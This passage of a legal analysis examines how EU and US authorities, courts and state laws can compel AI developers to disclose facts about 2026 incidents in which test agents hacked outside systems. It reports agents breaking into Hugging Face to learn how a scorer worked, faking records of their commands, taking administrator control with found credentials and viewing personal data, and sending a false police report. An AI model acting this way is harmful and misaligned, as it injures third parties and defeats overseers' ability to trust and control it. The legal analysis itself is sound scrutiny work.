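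In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a group of organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament made a broader complaint about the code, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. The arithmetic on samples suggests that the AI Office already has some of the access it would need to do this. A shortage of staff to read what it could request may be the bigger constraint.

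### The first requests

The Commission first asked about the summer's incidents informally. According to a Reuters report of 31 July 2026, carried by Euronext, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before the incidents became public, and that the Commission would see whether a more formal follow-up was needed.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Two days later, Borak (2026) wrote in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman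 had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

The August letter's title could lead a developer to think that answering is optional. Under Article 75a, a company need not answer a "simple request", although it can be fined if it answers and misleads the AI Office. Agence Europe described the same distinction in the member states' draft of the Omnibus. Under Article 91, which contains no such distinction, the company "shall supply" the information. A developer that treated the letter as optional because of its title would therefore be taking a considerable risk. The Commission could rule out the argument by using a different title.

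On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays Euronews's account that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified this account. In a speech the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but she did not name the companies. *KI-Angriffe* reports that she named both in an interview with the German news agency dpa. The Commission has confirmed that it sent the requests, but the description of its actions as "investigating"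 came from the press.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the two companies more specific questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. According to a spokesperson's summary, which Uuk relays from the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

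Asking how many incidents there were is a good question because one undisclosed case would prove the answer wrong. But if the Commission used the Act's definition of a serious incident, a company could leave out every escape that caused no measurable harm. A company would find it harder to avoid a question about every time an agent reached a system outside its test environment. Companies also sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing, as Virkkunen pointed out.

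In early December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Accounts of the autumn differ slightly. Bloomberg's sources dated the questions about the incidents to October, while Virkkunen gave 6 November. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November, but KultureGeek is a small technology site and no other outlet gives that date. If its count is right, the October reports may have concerned the August requests. By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, preliminary findings or a fine under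 these rules.

### Whether the Act covers a test before release

OpenAI and Anthropic both say the attacks happened during testing. If the AI Act does not apply to tests of unreleased models, the Commission may have no breach to punish, however much it learns about the attacks.

The narrow reading has strong support in the text. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They have a reason to emphasise this gap because they want new liability rules to fill it, but Benifei also knows what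 the negotiators agreed. The Next Web applies the same reading to the Hugging Face attack, noting that OpenAI described the model chiefly responsible as an internal model it never released.

The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have explained its position differently. It told Soares that developers' duties apply across a model's "entire lifecycle", beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the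 EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A developer could therefore break the Act by running a careless test that harmed nobody under the first interpretation, but not under the unnamed official's.

The Act's text also supports the broad reading. In a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic are such providers, regardless of what else they develop internally. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

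The exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but this exception fits the case badly. The Act defines such a test as one of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Although the agents reached real companies, nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The narrow reading seems stronger when the incident was caused only by a model that was never released. Oddly, though, that reading would exempt a model its developer considered too dangerous to release from rules that cover the developer's safer products. The broad reading is stronger if a model involved in the incident was already on the EU market, or if the developer relied on the same faulty safeguards for models on that market.

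Which of these situations applies depends on the facts. The Commission has already asked which models were involved, and could also ask when each one went on the EU market and which safeguards it shared with the models in the test. A developer might refuse to answer, arguing that the Act does not cover the test. The Commission could reply that it needs the facts to determine whether the Act applies, and the developer would risk a fine if the EU's courts agreed with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to reply, so the dispute has not yet kept the Commission from getting answers.

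## What American regulators, courts and states can require

American officials can put an AI developer's engineers under oath, and so can the lawyers for someone who sues the company. The European Commission, by contrast, has no clear power to make engineers answer questions about an unreleased model. The main federal investigation of AI developers relies on general consumer-protection law. California, New York and Illinois have added their own laws for the most capable models.

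### How a civil investigative demand works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, it can issue a subpoena called a civil investigative demand before it sues anyone. The demand can require documents, written answers, testimony under oath or any combination of these. The FTC can send one to anyone who may have relevant information, including an evaluator or former employee it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

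Each FTC demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply to it, and describe the documents precisely enough for the company to identify them. A commissioner must sign it under a resolution the agency has passed. In November 2023 the FTC passed a ten-year resolution covering investigations of AI products and services.

The information must be relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is deceptive if a company tells consumers something that matters to their choices and is likely to mislead a reasonable person. If the developer in the network-attack example had advertised that its model could not break into a protected network, the 150 excluded runs would be plainly relevant, because three of them suggest that the advertisement was false. If the developer told customers nothing about this, the FTC would probably have to investigate unfairness instead.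 Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh.

When a company produces documents in response to an FTC demand, someone who knows how they were collected must swear that it has produced everything the demand required. Any written answers must also be under oath. These sworn statements resemble the written representations that auditors collect and have the same weakness, because they cover only what the FTC asked for.

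The FTC takes testimony in private. The witness swears an oath, a stenographer records the questions and answers, and the witness's lawyer may attend and give advice. The lawyer can object to a question based on a legal right or privilege, including the witness's privilege against self-incrimination, but may not otherwise interrupt. Witnesses can correct the transcript, giving their reasons.

The FTC can also demand testimony from the company itself. The agency lists the subjects, and the company chooses the witnesses. Under FTC rules, they must testify about what the company knows or could reasonably find out, and their testimony binds the company. An engineer testifying for herself can truthfully say that she does not know what happened to the other 150 runs, but a company witness would have to ask colleagues first.

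A company that objects to a demand must first discuss it with FTC staff, usually within 14 days. It can then petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it or before the deadline for answering, whichever comes first. The FTC publishes these petitions, apart from confidential details. Filing one therefore usually reveals that the company is under investigation, so many companies prefer to negotiate.

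If a company ignores a civil investigative demand, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce it, because the agency cannot fine the company for ignoring it. Since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Morton Salt* in 1950, judges have generally asked whether the demand is within the agency's authority, whether it is too indefinite and whether the information is reasonably relevant. They do not require the agency to show first that the company broke the law. If the company disobeys the court's order, the judge can punish it for contempt.

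This means a company risks less at first by refusing than it would under the EU's AI Act. But a person who knowingly lies about something material, under oath or to a federal agency, can go to prison for up to five years, whereas the European Commission's fines for misleading answers fall on the company.

The FTC can compare companies across an industry by issuing orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which require companies to file special reports. This works better than demanding documents from one company at a time. Civil investigative demands are also compulsory. The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) explains that the agency uses 6(b) orders to study a market and civil investigative demands to investigate particular conduct.

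On 28 October 2026 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to nine companies about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The orders define documents to include chats, texts, and material on employees' own devices and in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. A safety investigation using the same definition could obtain an engineer's conversation with a chatbot about how to describe three awkward successes. The FTC also complained that its 2024 pricing study had questioned only consultancies and "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". A safety investigation that questioned outside evaluators but not developers could have the same problem.

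### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September 2026, after months of incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems. One of Anthropic's models had also sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Reuters described the investigation as the first official American law-enforcement action over rogue AI agents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

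The reports about the investigation do not all rest on equally good evidence.

| Date | Reported step | Who is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The investigation covers the whole industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR | A senior FTC official whom Reuters did not name |
| 14 October | The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | An FTC spokesperson; Anthropic also disclosed its own demand |
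| 14 October | Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | One unnamed person |
| 14 October | The FTC will send demands to third-party AI organisations and plans to question top executives | One unnamed person |
| 26 October | The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies | An FTC spokesperson, who named no individuals or other companies |

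The unnamed person's account comes from *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Later events support parts of it. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reported that the spokesperson had confirmed that the agency sent the subpoenas. Eleven days after Curi's first report, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands for testimony had followed. Anthropic's own description of its demand, summarised in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), lists consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. That is consistent with the unnamed person's list, but it does not confirm the number of pages.

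CBS News also wrote that the FTC could make the companies testify "before Congress". This looks like a mistake, since people who receive these demands testify to the agency. Infobae reported that, by 4 November, the FTC had not set a public date for the testimony, taken legal action against either company or confirmed any demand to OpenAI's executives.

The FTC has not explained why its probe includes METR. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the agency expected to demand information within weeks, but METR may be only a witness. It would be a useful one because its private report on the Hugging Face attack contains passages of the agents' reasoning that OpenAI did not let it publish. An FTC demand could cover that report despite the confidentiality agreement, but developers may show evaluators less if they expect the FTC to read the evaluators'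 files.

The text of the demands is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how well the FTC worded its questions. A demand for "documents concerning security incidents", for example, would let each company decide which escapes counted as incidents. The marketing materials may matter as much, because to bring a deception case the FTC needs both a claim the company made to consumers and evidence that the claim was misleading.

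The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions they had received, not acting on their own. He made the statement to Reuters in September. It is partly a factual claim, which could be checked against the logs. People had given the agents a task but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Both parts of Ferguson's statement therefore seem to need qualification.

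### Statements in a share offering

Anthropic made several new factual statements in the prospectus for its share offering, which it published on 26 October, before the FTC had questioned anyone. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if such a filing misstates an important fact or leaves out one that readers need to avoid being misled.

According to Almazora, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error during testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. While working on a task that could not be completed, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's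 personal data. The company also disclosed a delay that outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves. It had put off pre-training its next base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft.

Most of these statements are specific enough to check. Anthropic also says it found no evidence of the models trying to evade human oversight, but this is harder to assess without knowing what staff searched. An FTC lawyer could ask an executive under oath which transcripts they read and who decided what counted as evasion.

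### One test result in a lawsuit

Once someone sues a developer, each side can demand evidence from the other. Suppose an attacker uses the developer's model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues in federal court. The hospital's lawyers suspect that the model succeeded at a similar attack during testing. They can use three tools under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to find out whether it did.

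| Tool | What the hospital asks for | What it should get |
|---|---|---|
| Document production, Rule 34 | Every log, fault record and message about network-attack runs that staff started before release, including excluded runs | The list of 200 runs, the record of three successes and the engineer's messages about them |
| A company witness, Rule 30(b)(6) | Testimony on how staff decided which runs to exclude, and who saw the results | The company's explanation, under oath |
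| Requests for admission, Rule 36 | An admission that the model reached the protected machine in at least three runs before release | "Admitted", a specific denial, or a detailed reason why the company can do neither |

The developer normally has 30 days to respond to the request for documents. If it objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything as a result, so the hospital can tell whether more documents exist. The documents must be relevant to the lawsuit, and the cost of finding them must be proportionate to what is at stake. These limits still allow very large requests. In a New York copyright case in November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

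The logs may show that an engineer marked three successful runs as faulty without recording why. The hospital can question the engineer personally, but the engineer might have left the company or forgotten. Under Rule 30(b)(6), the hospital can instead name the developer as the witness and describe the subjects it wants to cover. The two sides must discuss the subjects, and the developer then chooses who will speak for it. That person must find out what the developer knows about those subjects and, unlike an ordinary witness, can't avoid a question by saying they weren't there.

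The developer has some control because it chooses the witness, and it can send a calm manager who has learned the facts from its lawyers. The hospital can still ask which people and records the manager consulted. It can question each witness for up to seven hours, unless the court or the parties change the limit. The testimony is evidence against the developer, though most federal courts let the developer contradict it later if it can explain the change.

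Admissions under Rule 36 are the hardest for a developer to dispute later. If the developer does not answer or object to a request to admit a fact within 30 days, the court treats the fact as admitted. The fact is then conclusively established for that lawsuit, and the developer cannot bring a witness to dispute it unless the judge allows it to withdraw the admission. An employee's statement admitted as evidence under the hearsay rule is weaker, because the company can still argue that the employee was wrong.

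The rule's requirements for answers are more useful than its deadline, because a large company with competent lawyers will rarely miss the deadline and judges may excuse a late answer. The developer can say it doesn't know only if it has made a reasonable inquiry. If only part of a request is true, it must admit that part. The developer might answer, "Admitted that three runs reached the protected machine; denied that these were valid tests, because staff had left a password in a file." The hospital then doesn't have to prove the three events and can concentrate on the dispute over the password. If the developer falsely denies a fact and the hospital proves it, the court can make the developer pay the cost of proving it.

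The hospital should therefore put one fact in each request and send the requests after it has read the documents. It can attach the run log and ask the developer to admit that the log is genuine. Rule 36 also allows requests about opinions, but if the hospital asked the developer to admit that its testing was inadequate, the developer would deny it.

An admission under Rule 36 counts only in the lawsuit in which the company made it. If a second hospital sues, its lawyers have to seek their own admissions. They may still be able to use documents and testimony from the first case, unless the judge in that case ordered the parties to keep them confidential.

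### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October, the same day that the FTC sent its demands. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. The Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* reports that the states also allege that the company released increasingly powerful models without adequate safeguards or testing. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

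"Adequate" is a judgement, so the states' lawyers will need to find the facts it is based on. They could start with the Arkansas complaint's allegation that OpenAI's "employees repeatedly raised serious safety concerns". If that is true, there should be messages with names and dates. The lawyers could request them, ask a company witness who received them, and then ask OpenAI to admit that a particular employee objected in writing before a particular release.

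Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

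The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week so it could release the model before a Google launch. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. The test plan, its revisions and the dates on the results could show whether the allegation is true. A company witness could explain who made any changes to the schedule and identify any tests staff dropped. The parents' lawyers could then ask OpenAI to admit the number of days between the first safety test and the release.

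All these cases began in state courts, which have their own rules. Florida's versions of the three tools closely resemble the federal ones. In California, an unanswered request for admission becomes an admission only if the other side asks for and gets a court order, which the company can avoid by serving a proper answer before the hearing. This difference from the federal rule matters in the Raine case and in three further lawsuits against OpenAI that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

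Lawyers can use these tools only on matters relevant to their own case. A lawsuit about a chatbot's conversations with children would give them little reason to demand the logs of a cyberattack test. A dangerous test that harmed nobody may never lead to a lawsuit, because a plaintiff generally needs an injury to sue over. State attorneys general can often issue subpoenas to investigate before they sue. The Tribune reports that Alabama, California, Montana and New Mexico have been examining OpenAI over safety and security.

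### What California and New York make developers disclose

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to make certain statements without being asked. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York adopted similar thresholds in the final version of its RAISE Act.

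| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
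| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years.

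These documents list commitments an examiner can ask about, but they contain summaries rather than logs. In the network-attack example, the developer could satisfy the duty to give a result by publishing "the model failed all 50 runs", unless that statement was misleading.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected.

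Suppose the developer's head of communications wrote "the model never succeeded" after reading a summary of the 50 counted runs. She may have believed it, but whether publishing it was reasonable would depend on whether anyone asked about the other runs and what the engineers replied. If the head of safety had read the three successful transcripts and approved the sentence anyway, the developer would have a much harder time claiming the exception.

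SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false claim about a model's ability to steal one customer's password would probably fall outside the ban. The ban also covers smaller developers, but only large ones face the law's civil penalties, and only California's attorney general can seek them.

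SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. OpenAI could not avoid this duty by arguing that it never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

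Incident reports are a weaker source. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Hugging Face attack apparently caused neither. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the agents faked records of their commands, so an official could argue that the attack qualified. OpenAI could reply that small experiments did not increase the risk of a catastrophe.

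If the attack did qualify, California's deadline was 4 August, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July if the RAISE Act had been in force. A short deadline gets officials a statement before the company has settled on its account, but that first statement is more likely to contain mistakes. Officials should ask for a dated correction later and keep both versions.

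### Who checks the statements

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to hire an independent auditor. SB 53 makes a large developer describe how it uses outside assessors, but the developer can comply by disclosing that they played only a small part.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Developers covered by the law will then no longer be able to avoid an audit by declining to sign a contract. The audit's findings will still depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor given only the published framework and the company's written procedures can check only whether the two match. Annual audits also leave gaps, because a developer may train and replace several models between them.

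Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given developers a reason to show certifiers their safety evidence. But developers would also have chosen their certifiers, and certifiers competing for customers may ask easier questions.

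Under AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, auditors would have had to enrol with a state agency before carrying out an AI audit that state law required, and anyone could have reported misconduct by an enrolled auditor. This would have helped the state identify dishonest or careless auditors, but it would not have given auditors more access to developers' records.

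## Where factual questions end and legal compliance begins

An official who can make a developer say how many tests it ran cannot always make it say that it broke the law. In the EU, the limit comes from the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to be forced to admit one's own offence. European courts have given companies a narrow version of this right, mostly in cases about cartels, where competitors secretly agree on prices. American companies have no such right, although their employees do. Auditors have a different problem, because however much they know, only a court can finally decide whether a developer broke the law.

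### What a company must answer in Europe

The European rule dates from 18 October 1989, when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a complaint by the French chemicals company Orkem. The European Commission suspected Orkem of fixing prices and had sent it a long questionnaire. According to the case summary *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the court allowed the Commission to demand documents about producers' meetings and to ask about the circumstances of the meetings and the capacity in which people attended. But it rejected a request for details of "every step or concerted measure" the producers had considered or taken to support prices, because Orkem could hardly answer without admitting to price-fixing.

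The Commission can therefore compel a company to state facts and hand over documents, even to help prove an infringement, but it cannot compel an answer that might involve admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself. The Court of Justice (1989) gave the same reasons in a parallel case about Solvay, a Belgian chemicals group, where it struck out three questions and upheld the rest of the Commission's decision. It also said that the Commission may ask for more facts when it already has proof, such as how long an infringement lasted. If this rule applies to AI, a developer could not refuse to list its test runs because officials had already seen the log.

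The best guide to wording questions is the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001). The Commission suspected Mannesmann, a German maker of steel tubes, of attending meetings at which European and Japanese producers agreed on prices. It asked the company four questions, three of them almost identical, and threatened a penalty of 1,000 ecus (the euro's predecessor) for each day the company did not answer. Mannesmann refused to answer any of the questions, and the court examined each part of them.

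| What the Commission asked for | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The date, place and participating firms for each meeting since 1984 | Mannesmann must answer | The request was purely factual |
| The names of Mannesmann's representatives, and their travel documents | Mannesmann must answer | The request was purely factual, and the documents already existed |
| Invitations, agendas, minutes and internal memos | Mannesmann must hand them over | The documents already existed |
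| For any meeting without documents, a description of its purpose and decisions | Mannesmann may refuse | The Commission suspected that the purpose was to fix prices, so a description might be an admission |
| How four agreements from 1962 related to the meetings, and how far each had influenced the other | Mannesmann may refuse | The company would have to assess decisions that the Commission saw as possible infringements |

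The request for a description was factual in the ordinary sense, since a witness could have said what the producers decided. The court rejected it because those decisions were the suspected offence. Under the European rule, the examiner therefore has to consider both whether a record or witness could settle the answer and how close the answer comes to the infringement.

Under the ruling, a company must hand over any minutes that exist, even if they contain a description it could have refused to write. In the network-attack example, the Commission could demand the minutes of the meeting at which the developer decided to release its model. If nobody took minutes, the developer would have more room to refuse to describe the decision. The Commission could still ask who attended the meeting, when it took place and which test results they had.

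It is less clear whether a company must give an opinion that admits nothing. A developer asked whether a success rate of 5.8% is acceptable would have to make a judgement, but neither answer would necessarily concede a breach. As the rule is usually stated, a company can refuse only answers that might involve an admission. In one passage, however, the Court of First Instance wrote that a company need only answer purely factual questions and produce existing documents, which would let the developer decline. An examiner can avoid the dispute by asking who at the company considered 5.8% acceptable, and when.

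### Documents that incriminate

SGL Carbon, a German company that makes graphite electrodes for steel furnaces, had taken part in a worldwide cartel. A lower court decided that the company did not have to hand over notes and working papers from the cartel's meetings. The Court of Justice reversed that decision in *Commission of the European Communities v SGL Carbon AG* (2006). A company may not withhold a document because producing it would incriminate the company, but it can later dispute the Commission's interpretation of the document.

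The court agreed with SGL that the Commission had gone too far in asking about the purpose and results of meetings. These questions covered about a fifth of the information the Commission wanted. The court took an extra 4% off SGL's fine because SGL had answered them anyway. It gave no credit for SGL's answer to another question, about which competitors the company had warned of the coming inspections, because SGL had left out one of them. The court said that SGL did not have to answer that question, but had chosen to answer it misleadingly. A developer with a right not to answer a question should therefore either stay silent or answer it fully.

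The Commission can also make a company compile facts that are scattered across its records. Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) explains in *The Right to Avoid Self-incrimination* that the EU courts accepted this in a case about the chipmaker Qualcomm, because the new document would contain only existing facts. By the same reasoning, if the developer in the network-attack example had 200 transcripts and no summary, the Commission could require a table of every run with its date and result. The developer could not refuse on the grounds that it keeps no records in that form.

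Van Cleynenbreugel describes two further limits on the privilege. The privilege protects a company only against compulsion, which in competition law means a formal decision ordering it to answer, so a company that answers a voluntary request cannot complain later that it incriminated itself. The privilege also does not stop anyone else from supplying the information. Hugging Face could tell the Commission what the agents did to its servers, and OpenAI could not use the privilege to prevent that.

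Companies have a separate defence against requests that are too broad. The Commission must have reasonable grounds for a request, and the request must be necessary for the investigation and proportionate to it. A developer might use this defence against a demand for every internal message about safety since the company's founding, but it would probably not work against a request for one model's test log.

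### What an individual can refuse

Individuals have a much wider right to silence. In 2012 Consob, the Italian financial regulator, fined a man identified as DB €300,000 for insider trading. It fined him another €50,000 for postponing his hearing several times and then declining to answer questions at it. Italy's Constitutional Court asked whether EU law required a penalty for his silence.

In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice held that authorities may not punish an individual for refusing to give answers that might establish their liability for a crime, or for an administrative offence with penalties severe enough to count as criminal. This right to silence covers questions of fact as well as confessions, because prosecutors may use a fact to secure a conviction or a heavier penalty. It does not excuse refusing to attend a hearing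 or repeatedly delaying it. The court also refused to apply the cartel cases by analogy, since those concern penalties on companies.

eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings* identifies two situations in which the right applies: when the proceedings themselves may lead to a penalty of a criminal nature, and when prosecutors may use the evidence in a criminal case against the same person. The second matters more for AI engineers. Fines for developers under Article 101 of the AI Act fall on the company, so an engineer who explains the 150 excluded runs does not risk such a fine herself. To stay silent, she would probably have to show that her answer could expose her to some other penalty, perhaps under a national law on computer crime.

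Even if she could, the developer would still have to answer. The Commission could ask the developer for the exclusion rule, the date she wrote it and the fault she recorded for each run. The developer would have to get the answers from its files or from someone else.

### Whether these cases apply to the AI Act

EU legislators included the *Orkem* rule in a recital of the 2003 competition regulation. A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose but does not itself create duties. In the wording Van Cleynenbreugel quotes, companies "cannot be forced to admit they have committed an infringement", but they must answer factual questions and provide documents.

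The Digital Markets Act includes the duty to answer the Commission's factual questions but not the protection against compelled admissions. Under recital 82, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Investigative, enforcement and monitoring powers*, "undertakings are obliged to answer factual questions and to provide documents", but the recital does not mention admissions.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains neither half of that rule. Article 94 gives developers some procedural rights, such as a hearing before a decision, but neither it nor Article 91 states whether a developer must admit a breach. Applying *Orkem* and the later cases to AI developers is therefore an inference that no court has tested.

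It is a fairly strong inference that the limit in *Orkem* also protects AI developers. Like the AI Act, the regulation in force when the court decided *Orkem* did not mention a right to silence, as the Court of First Instance acknowledged in 2001. The judges derived the limit from the rights of the defence, which companies have in any proceedings that may end in a penalty. The Commission must also respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights whichever law it enforces. It would be surprising if a developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover had less protection than the steel-tube maker in the 2001 case.

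When the protection begins is harder to predict. In competition law, it begins with the formal decision that compels an answer. Article 91 has no such step, so a court might treat every request under it as compulsory, even the August letters that the AI Office called simple requests. A developer that answered a request and later claimed it had been forced to incriminate itself would have to explain why it had not objected at the time.

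Developers might also ask for more protection than the cartel cases give. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considers how much pressure the authorities applied, how they used the material and what safeguards existed. Van Cleynenbreugel notes that the court once treated existing documents as outside the privilege but has recently decided such disputes case by case. The court has also accepted that an overriding public interest can justify a demand for documents in some administrative cases, and preventing large-scale harm from AI would be an obvious candidate for such an interest. So far the EU courts have kept their own rule for companies.

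### American companies and their employees

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court decided that companies cannot claim this protection. A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies, to produce its papers. The court reasoned that a company gets its powers from the state, which keeps the right to find out whether the company has abused them. The court also thought the order was too broad. American companies still object to how much an official has demanded much more often than they object to incriminating themselves.

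In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the court applied the same approach to the person who holds a company's records. Prosecutors wanted records from companies of which Randy Braswell was president and sole shareholder, so handing the records over might incriminate him. The court ruled five to four that he still had to produce them, although prosecutors could not tell a jury that he was the one who had done so. A head of safety who holds the developer's only copy of the run log would be in the same position.

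The rules for an employee's testimony differ from those for records she holds. She can refuse to answer even a simple factual question if the answer could help prosecutors convict her of a crime, but only if there is a real risk of prosecution. California's SB 53 has only civil penalties, so an engineer could not refuse to say whether staff had skipped a test merely because the answer would show that her employer broke that law. She might be able to refuse if the answer would also show that she had lied to a federal agency. If she stays silent in a civil lawsuit in which she is a party, the jury may be allowed to hold it against her.

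A company cannot use its employees' silence to avoid answering. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court wrote that a company sent written questions in a lawsuit must appoint someone who can answer them without self-incrimination. The hospital suing over the network attack could therefore get the developer's account of the 150 exclusions from a manager who had read the log, even if the engineer refused to speak.

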